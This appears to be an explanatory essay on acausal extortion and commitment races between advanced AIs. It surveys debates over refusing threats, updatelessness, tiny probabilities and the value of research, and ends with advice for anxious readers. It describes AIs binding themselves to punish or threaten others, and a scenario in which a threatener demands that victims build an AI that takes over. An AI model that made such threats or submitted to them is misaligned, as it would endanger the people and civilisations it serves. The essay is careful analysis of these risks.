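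One commenter asked what would stop the countess from committing never to respond to blackmail. Another answered that whoever commits first wins. A third objected that there is no "first", because an agent's source code already settles what it will do in every situation. The third seems right that when an agent commits doesn't matter between programs that can read each other, but it still matters whether either policy takes account of the other. If the baron has committed to revealing the affair unless she pays, and she has committed to never paying, both lose 100.

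The difficulty is familiar from older work on deterrence. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture given in 1959, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can then accept the victim's choice or punish. The threatener has to convince the victim that it would carry out the punishment even if doing so left it worse off. The baron could do this with an unbreakable commitment to punish, but the countess would benefit just as much from an unbreakable commitment to refuse.

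### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair demands

Agents are in a commitment race when each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to. Yudkowsky thinks such races arise only between agents that react foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. He illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't.

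Yudkowsky considers $5 each a fair split of $10. If the other player demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player therefore expects slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for the fair share. Making the demand earlier, or in a way that can't be withdrawn, doesn't help the other player. Yudkowsky still gets $4 most of the time, whereas a player who rejected every unfair split would get nothing.

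The same rule applies to Alice's threat. She gains nothing from Bob without a threat, so he only has to make sure that she would expect to lose by threatening him. With her payoffs, he can pay with any probability below one third. Against a threatener with 1,000 units to gain and one to lose, the limit falls below 0.1%. The rule is less strict than flat refusal when the threatener risks a lot, but almost the same when it risks very little.

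Bob also has to know Alice's payoffs to find the limit. A LessWrong user who worked out the rule for several games recommends not giving in when the payoffs are unknown.

He would also need to distinguish threats from ordinary consequences. A bank that will repossess his house unless he pays the mortgage is not extorting him in this sense. Repossession serves the bank's interests whether or not the prospect of it makes him pay, so ignoring the bank would not deter it.

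Wei Dai doubts that the example extends to a general theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and doesn't know how to build Yudkowsky's reasoning into a decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't know how to resolve a basic structural problem, and that he had only been describing properties a solution should have. His confidence that sound agents will avoid commitment races therefore rests on his expectation that a solution exists.

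### Committing before thinking

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo set out the opposing worry in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether their present options result from somebody's past bad behaviour. He calls them both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more threats.

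Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control those who commit later. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws away their steering wheel wins if the other driver can still steer.

Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, and not necessarily on which acts earlier in time. Kokotajlo argues that in acausal bargaining, others may be observing an agent's thoughts and deciding on that basis, so the agent can't bluff and is under constant pressure to commit before thinking any longer.

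A threatener that considered whether its targets would refuse might conclude that they would, and give up. It could therefore gain by committing to punish refusal before it considers the question, which is a problem for the refuser. If the target turns out to have committed to refusing, the threatener would do better not to punish, but it has already bound itself to punish anyway.

Agents can end up fighting even if they only want to resist bullies. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing unreasonable demands, but use different formulas for what is reasonable. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

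Suppose the two AIs are dividing 100 stars, and one could use all 100 while the other could use only 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The other solution gives about 67 to the first and 33 to the second. If each AI uses the formula that gives it more, they claim 117 stars between them. Each then sees the other's claim as bullying, and both have committed themselves to fight.

Kokotajlo argues that even an AI wiser than people might commit before it was wise enough to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because each AI would gain by committing sooner even though all would benefit from thinking longer. To the objection that devastating threats are rare in human society, he replies that an AI can bind itself by altering its code, can more easily prove that it has done so, and may be harder to retaliate against. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten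 to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but who luckily couldn't bind herself to do it.

His argument matters much less when the targets are humans. An agent gains from committing early only if others find out about the commitment and adjust to it. People can't find out what a future AI has committed to, so it gains nothing by committing before they do.

### Will real AIs be sound enough?

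Kokotajlo largely agrees with Yudkowsky about rational agents, but is less sure that the AIs people build will be rational in this way. Developers might build in one of the standard decision theories, or an AI might pick up bad ideas about bargaining while it is still immature. By the time it could correct these flaws, it might already be in a commitment race.

Wei Dai is more pessimistic because humans handle threats badly. They give in to empty threats, governments often negotiate with terrorists, and the heroes of popular films give in to villains. If AIs learn from people or defer to them about threats, the AIs may be no better at refusing. Future threats may also be so unlike any in human history that people's instincts will be even less reliable.

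Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. A society of AIs might likewise protect members who would otherwise give in. Wei Dai thought exploitation could be much worse than among humans, who must keep the people they exploit alive and reasonably content. A threatener in another universe could demand that its victims build an AI with the threatener's values and let it take over.

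Agents with good defences also reduce the incentive to race to commit first. Kokotajlo points out that committing to an exploitative demand is attractive to an agent that expects others to give in, but it wastes resources and makes enemies if most of them refuse. He thinks real AIs are unlikely to start out like the agents in his argument, which care only about consequences, and may inherit defences against exploitation from their training or from human culture. He is optimistic overall, but still thinks the risk is serious enough to be one of his main priorities.

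### Why a fair policy might not be enough

DiGiovanni argues that people who trust good decision theory to remove threats overlook how much this depends on the other side. He considers a policy much like Yudkowsky's, in which an agent makes fair demands and rejects unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. This policy prevents conflict if virtually every capable agent follows it with a compatible idea of fairness, or if the other side chooses its own policy as a best response to it. He doubts that either condition will reliably hold.

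An agent that follows the fair policy does not adjust it to suit its opponent, because an opponent could exploit that. The opponent may refuse to adjust for the same reason, and may make an unconditional demand because it expects many agents to give in. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's rule, a LessWrong commenter observed that a target and a threatener therefore face much the same choice. Each does better if the other gives in. Cooperation between targets might favour refusal, but the commenter thought that other factors might favour threats.

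A shared decision theory also doesn't guarantee compatible policies. Two AIs might both follow functional decision theory but describe the situation differently, notice different evidence or start with different expectations about their opponents. They might also have learned to bargain against different opponents. The best way to bargain depends on the opponent, so DiGiovanni sees no single method that all capable agents would converge on.

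He discusses another of Yudkowsky's proposals, for agents that disagree about what is fair. Each starts from the outcome it considers fair, then makes a series of offers that are slightly worse for the other side and worse still for itself. If their ideas of fairness aren't too far apart, the agents meet in between. They lose a little value but avoid conflict, and neither gains by making a larger initial demand.

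As with surrogate goals, it is hard to get both agents to take part. DiGiovanni imagines a misaligned AI that opts out because it is confident its well-meaning opponent will back down if they don't use the procedure, and suspects the opponent would demand more if they did. The opponent could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded without the procedure.

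None of this changes his expectation that smart agents will mostly avoid catastrophic conflict.

### Does updatelessness settle it?

A common hope is that superintelligences will escape the problem by being updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before they learned the facts of their present situation. A coin toss shows why this is appealing. If the coin lands heads, someone asks you for $100. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when an ordinary agent would keep its $100.

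Refusing to give in to a threat that will be carried out may be the worse choice once the threat has been made, yet still be part of a policy that deters most threats.

Martín Soto, who has studied updatelessness with the researcher Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that it does not solve most such problems. Learning what an opponent has committed to can help an agent avoid a crash, but it also lets the opponent steer the agent. The agent can prevent this by ignoring the commitment, but then it may crash. Soto sees this as a basic trade-off between the benefits of learning and bargaining power.

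An agent can work out what its opponent is likely to do just by thinking about the opponent's incentives. A frightened agent might therefore commit to being aggressive after very little thought, to avoid discovering a reason to back down. Learning everything and then deciding what to ignore doesn't solve the problem. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, its opponent can still influence it, and if it doesn't, the agent has gained nothing by learning.

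Suppose that in a game of chicken, winning is worth 5, a fair agreement to let a coin decide is worth 2 on average, and a crash is worth −100. An updateless agent that could count on the fair agreement should commit to driving straight only if it is more than about 97% sure that the other will swerve. If a crash is worth −1 instead, it needs to be just over 50% sure. Both agents may start out confident enough to commit, in which case they crash. DiGiovanni likewise argues that two updateless agents in effect choose simultaneously, and that nothing guarantees they start with the same beliefs.

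Yudkowsky thought this picture of agents afraid to learn misdescribed updatelessness. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything safely because it responds to new information as its earlier self would have wanted. This answers the worry that learning is itself dangerous, but what the earlier self would have wanted depends on what it believed about its opponents. Soto had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would begin with compatible beliefs.

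He allows that they might discover which subjects are safe to think about and then coordinate without trouble. But he thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most of them will settle on the same degree of updatelessness, and he thinks it equally unlikely that they will easily avoid commitment races. These are personal estimates about minds that don't exist yet, and Yudkowsky's contrary expectation is no better founded.

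### A proposal to commit before looking

In April 2025, a LessWrong user proposed a simpler solution in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The post describes a civilisation whose friendly superintelligence simulates alternative histories. In one, it finds an AI that cares only about making paperclips. That AI has foreseen that others will simulate it, and threatens to punish any who don't make paperclips for it. The civilisation inspects the AI's code, finds that the threat is real, and obeys.

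According to the post, the civilisation should have committed, before it looked, never to give in and to answer any harm with half as much harm to the attacker. The paperclip AI, simulating the civilisation in turn, would then have seen that threatening it was pointless.

The post also denies that agents have to commit in a hurry. An agent can think for as long as it likes, provided it commits before it reads anyone else's commitment and before its reasoning takes too much computation for others to simulate. Each side would then choose a moderate demand, since it knows that the other hasn't seen its commitment either.

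The post offers a rule to limit the damage when the two demands overlap slightly. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie, leaving 49% for the other. Each side destroys anything the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment prompts a further, smaller one, and each side ends up with 47%.

Under the rule, losses grow as the demands overlap more. For every point above 50% that both sides claim, each ends up three points below 50%. If both claim 60%, they keep 20% each and destroy the remaining 60% of the pie. If both claim two thirds, nothing is left. The author expects superintelligences to guess each other's demands well enough to avoid this, which is roughly what Soto and DiGiovanni doubt.

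On 13 April the author gave the solution a 75% chance of working. It depended on each side being able to think carefully about its own commitment without accidentally imagining the other side accurately enough to learn of a threat.

Three days later the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that has bound itself to refuse all other threats might still yield to a threatener that committed itself irrevocably before realising that anyone would make this exception. Yielding spares the agent a punishment, and it doesn't seem to encourage more threats, because the exception excludes everyone who committed in the hope of benefiting from it. But if many agents adopt it, threateners that commit without thinking will get what they demand, and the race starts again.

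A commenter had suggested that refusing even these threateners could discourage the earlier decision to become an agent that can't back down. If threateners often hide how they became so inflexible, targets will grow suspicious of all inflexible agents and refuse them too. The author thought this might be a better account than the original one, but only if a refusal could influence minds too simple to simulate the refuser. Otherwise, the refusal would come too late to affect the threatener's decision. The author came to think it possible that both kinds of mind share some simple reasoning, which might allow that influence.

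The proposal's remaining claim is that its rule can keep a small overlap between commitments from growing into a disaster. That would be useful, but it is far from showing that superintelligence makes commitment races easy to solve.

### Refused threats that still do harm

Kokotajlo points out that nobody can exploit a rock. Likewise, nobody can use threats to exploit an agent that never gives in to them, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. But someone who has already committed to punishing refusers can still harm such an agent. Another commenter agreed and added that the threatener need not be stupid, since the commitment may have been a good bet at the time.

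Extortion can fail to gain compliance in several ways. The threatener may foresee the refusal and never make the threat, or it may bluff and do nothing when the target refuses. It may also have committed itself to the punishment without taking the refusal into account, and then carry it out for no gain. In the last case, the extortion fails but the target still suffers the full harm.

Suppose 100 agents would each threaten an AI if they expected it to pay, and each would demand one unit of its resources. If the AI pays them all, it loses 100 units. If it is known to refuse, it deters 95 of them, but the other five have committed themselves blindly and punish it anyway. If it loses 10 units to each punishment, it loses 50 in total and is better off refusing. If it loses 50 units to each, it loses 250 and would have done better to pay, unless its refusal also discourages enough future agents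 from committing blindly.

An AI can know that refusing makes extortion unprofitable and still have a reason to give in. Nobody knows how common blind commitments would be. Kokotajlo and the commenter who agreed with him expect them to be rare. The commenter thinks only an agent with unusually extreme values and very little to lose would want to make one, but misaligned AIs might have such values.

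People who mainly want to prevent suffering also have to count the harm differently. In the example, a population of payers loses more resources to extortion than a population of refusers, but only the refusers suffer punishments. If p₁ is zero, a threatener gains nothing by punishing refusers, but this reduces the number of threats carried out only if threateners take the refusal into account before they commit themselves.

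## How much attention the remaining risk deserves

Blind commitments leave some risk even if acausal extortion almost never benefits the extortionist. When sceptics call the remaining risk negligible, they may mean that it is too improbable to act on, that its expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is small, or that nobody can do anything useful about it.

A risk can be negligible in one of these ways and not in another. The chance of dying on a short drive is far below 1 in 100,000, but a seat belt helps and takes a second to fasten, so people sensibly wear one. The Sun will almost certainly make Earth uninhabitable one day, which would be a disaster for anyone still living here, but we can do nothing useful about it this century.

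Yudkowsky's and Arnold's arguments are mostly about how probable acausal extortion of humans is. Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen argue that humanity's AIs could lose everything humanity owns and that work done now could help prevent this. The LessWrong commenter who saw no workable way to make progress doubted only that anyone can help. These positions are largely compatible. The remaining disputes are over how probable threats between AIs are and whether research today would make any difference to them.

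### Multiplying five conditions

Each of the five sceptical arguments gives a reason to doubt one condition that a threat has to meet. The two sides must predict each other well enough, modelling and punishment must take few resources compared with the gain, the threatener must be willing to follow through, rival threats and norms must not cancel the threat, and enough targets must give in. If, for illustration, each condition has a 10% chance of holding and the five are independent, the chance that all hold is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

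Now suppose that prediction, cost and follow-through all hold if agents can read each other's decision procedures, and all fail otherwise. The sceptic still gives each condition a 10% chance, but these three now count as one, so the chance that all five hold is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the earlier estimate.

These three conditions are probably correlated to some extent among advanced AIs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents a machine-checked theory, motivated by AI alignment, of games between programs that have access to each other's internal workings. In such a game, the target may be able to tell what the threatener will do, the threatener may be able to show that it has committed itself, and both may avoid having to run a simulation.

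Transparency would affect the other conditions too. A target with open code can show that it never gives in. If this cut the chance that enough targets give in from 10% to 1%, the total would fall back to 1 in 10,000. In its review of earlier work, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that the ability to simulate one another can help agents cooperate when distrust is the only barrier, but can also leave them worse off by enabling new threats. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger among advanced AIs.

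The implications of the final figure also depend on what it is a probability of. If 1 in 1,000 is the chance that a given pair of AIs ends up in a working threat, a population with a million such pairs would contain about 1,000 working threats. If it is the chance that such threats work among advanced AIs at all, there would most likely be none, but if there were any, there could be a great many. Either way, the calculation omits threateners that commit blindly, because they do their harm when targets refuse.

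For humans, the conditions also tend to hold or fail together, and mostly they fail. Someone who can't tell a real policy from a bluff gives a threatener no reason to follow through, and the same ignorance stops her working out what it wants or which of its rivals to fear. The sceptic therefore can't count these as three separate reassurances, but this hardly matters, because all three conditions require an insight into the threatener that humans are very unlikely to have. If the chance that a person alive today has enough insight into a future superintelligence is one in a million, and the conditions about cost and refusal each keep their 10%, the total is 1 in 100 million. The one in a million is as invented as the 10%, but it seems too high if anything.

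### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small estimate is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. If X is the disaster and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

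Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The same applies to the estimate of 1 in 100,000. A sceptic who is 95% sure of the argument, and thinks extortion would have a 1% chance of working if the argument were wrong, should put the total at about 1 in 2,000. Even 95% may be too confident. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and they treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws. Arguments that rest on unfinished decision theories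 and concern minds nobody has built surely go wrong more often.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's background theory, its model and its arithmetic. The arithmetic in the sceptical case is trivial, but the theory could be wrong about how agents without contact influence each other. The model could also leave something out, as the list of five conditions leaves out blind commitment.

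When the estimate of a risk is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it should usually raise the estimate, because almost any alternative is higher. For most other risks, such doubt could just as well lower it. A second argument based on different premises helps keep the estimate low, because both arguments would have to be wrong. Sceptics have a second argument for humans, but not for an AI that controls a civilisation's resources. Most people have so little influence over whether or when a superintelligence arrives that a threatener would gain almost nothing from them, even if they understood it perfectly.

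The chance that the sceptical case is mistaken doesn't give a frightened person a reason to obey. That chance makes it somewhat more likely that acausal threats can work on humans, but she still doesn't know what any threatener wants.

### Can vast stakes make up for a tiny probability?

If a civilisation's whole future is at stake, a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing it looks too large to ignore. On expected value theory, one multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a large enough stake can make up for any probability above zero, however small. Expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, has the same consequence unless it limits how much utility an outcome can have.

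Many people find the consequence absurd, and philosophers call it fanaticism. Wilkinson accepts it in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2020). He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative physics with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. His intuition favours preventing the death, but he distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites a finding that jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false positive was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000.

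Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* illustrates one argument for fanaticism, which proceeds by small steps. A 99.9999% chance of saving 10 billion lives seems far better than saving one life for certain. A 99.9998% chance of saving 10 billion times that many seems better still. If every step is an improvement, a long enough series ends in a gamble that will almost certainly save nobody but is still better than saving one life for certain.

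Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) takes the opposite view, that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever the stakes. Monton argues that someone who always maximises expected utility may be very likely to end up poor and near death for nothing, and has only one life to live. He finds his own threshold by considering a game in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first toss is heads, and doubles with each further toss. The expected prize is infinite, because each possible length of the game adds $1 to it, but Monton would pay only $50 to play. In effect, he counts only the first 50 lengths and ignores anything less likely than about 1 in 2 quadrillion.

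Monton's threshold for ignoring small probabilities does not help the sceptic much, because even 1 in 100,000 is billions of times above it. Getting below it would take sixteen independent conditions, each with a 10% chance of holding. A sceptic could choose a much higher threshold, but would then also have to ignore the risk of a car crash that justifies wearing a seat belt.

High thresholds also fail when small chances add up. Rethink Priorities describes a case from the philosopher Richard Chappell, in which a billion people could each launch a missile with a one in a billion chance of deflecting an asteroid that will otherwise kill everyone. If they all ignore chances below 1 in 100 million, nobody launches. The sceptic faces a similar problem, since one can divide acausal extortion into so many possible threateners that each one's probability falls below any threshold. *Some thoughts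 on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring possibilities before discounting any of them, which would require the sceptic to judge acausal threats as a class.

Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) shows that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive consequences. It must recommend giving up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain, permit passing up arbitrarily large potential gains to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or allow one option to beat a second and the second to beat a third without the first beating the third. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) concludes that people can rationally hold a range of attitudes to extreme risks, and that only the most sweeping versions of fanaticism and its opposite are irrational.

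Rethink Priorities offers a defence of discounting that suits extortion better than Monton's, because it depends on how good the evidence is. Just as someone whose ruler is marked only in centimetres can't say whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide, someone who can't tell from the evidence whether a chance is one in a billion or zero may be justified in treating it as zero. Rethink Priorities doubts this approach in the asteroid case, where building a missile might waste money but going without one could lead to extinction. It finds rounding down more acceptable when remote possibilities favour conflicting choices. A person deciding whether to obey a hypothetical AI is in that position, since obeying might avert a punishment, achieve nothing or provoke a rival.

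The case for studying conflict between AIs doesn't depend on such remote possibilities. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, distinguishes small probabilities from small differences in probability. A vote usually adds slightly to a chance of winning that was already substantial, rather than turning certain defeat into a slim hope of victory. Similarly, research might reduce the chance that AIs ruin one another through threats of any kind from, say, 5% to 4.999%. The difference is only 1 in 100,000, but neither probability is small enough to round to zero. Tarsney argues that anyone who refuses on principle to give much weight to such differences must give up something very plausible, such as the rule that preferences should not run in a circle.

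### Research now or later

All this assumes that research would reduce the danger. Thomas Larsen doubted this, writing on Manifund that acausal interactions are extremely difficult to think about. He still gave Oesterheld, Cooper and Nguyen's project the rest of his regranting budget, because people he trusted had spoken well of the team and he expected it to think carefully about the trade-offs. The team knew of nobody else working on the problem even close to full-time, so if the work is useful, a little money could make an unusually large difference.

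Suppose research on acausal extortion has a 70% chance of changing nothing, a 20% chance of reducing the danger by some amount and a 10% chance of increasing it by the same amount. On average, it reduces the danger by a tenth of that amount. If the 20% and 10% are swapped, it increases the danger by a tenth instead. Higher stakes multiply both results equally, so knowing that the stakes are astronomical doesn't help a funder decide whether to support the research unless they know which case applies.

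The research could plausibly do harm. If AIs learn to recognise sincere threats, threateners could have a reason to make them. Better methods of commitment are risky too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each takes time to check what the other has done, both may bind their successors before either finds out. The group therefore wants to speed up work specifically on cooperative kinds of commitment.

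Studying the risk can also spread ideas that are better left alone. The Manifund team has considered designing a policy for how AIs should handle users' requests about acausal interactions, so that well-meaning AIs neither learn nor reveal anything harmful. The team also planned to say little in public because the work is so esoteric, though it later drafted a series of explanatory posts. Keeping quiet also has drawbacks, as LessWrong's ban on discussing Roko's post showed.

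Some work would be useful even if no acausal threat ever occurs. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) tries to give language models something like the worthless certificate that Bob could learn to value as much as his money. The paper labels its test scenarios by features such as whether giving in would require lying, whether the threat is credible, and whether the response will affect later dealings. One experiment trains a model only on threats that would be immoral to carry out, such as threats of physical harm, and tests it on threats without that feature. An AI dealing with an unfamiliar civilisation would need to generalise what it had learned about threats in a similar way.

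Helping AIs reason well has similarly broad uses. In *Chi Nguyen's Shortform*, Nguyen asked for help collecting good and bad arguments about decision theory and other philosophy, to train a model that can judge critiques of arguments. Her team ultimately wants to make future AIs "acausally safe", but such a model could also find flaws in the team's own work.

The alternative to studying acausal extortion now is to leave it to later, more capable reasoners. They might quickly settle questions that bewilder people today, and they would be better placed to see which results are dangerous. Waiting does harm only if early AIs acquire habits that nobody can correct later, or if they have to respond to threats before anyone has thought them through. That favours work on keeping AIs correctable and on how they handle ordinary threats. Working out in detail how an acausal threat could succeed looks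 like a much worse use of time, since it can more easily wait and is more likely to help a threatener.

### Readers in distress

For most people who come across acausal extortion, the most likely harm is fear of it. LessWrong's moderators count about one frightened newcomer a month, including only those who try to post, and Arnold has found that explanation rarely helps them. Arnold had hoped that Critch's account of acausal norms would be calming, but one reader who had worried for about ten months found that it made the idea scarier because it suggested that agents could deal with one another without running simulations.

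The newcomer who worried about an alien complained that telling someone like him to think about something else was like telling a depressed person to be happy. A moderator thought a closer comparison was a depressed person who says life is bad for a particular reason and will still be depressed if a friend disproves it.

Arnold knows about 100 people who take acausal trade seriously but aren't worried about extortion. They go to work, hike, make music and see their friends. Their calm shows that a person can accept the theory and live normally, though it isn't evidence that the threats fail. Arnold admits that he has never watched anyone go from very worried to not worried, so his advice is a first guess. He recommends sleep, exercise, proper meals, time with friends and something else interesting to think about. For anyone who still can't stop thinking about it, he suggests a therapist,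 or a psychiatrist who can check for anxiety or depression.
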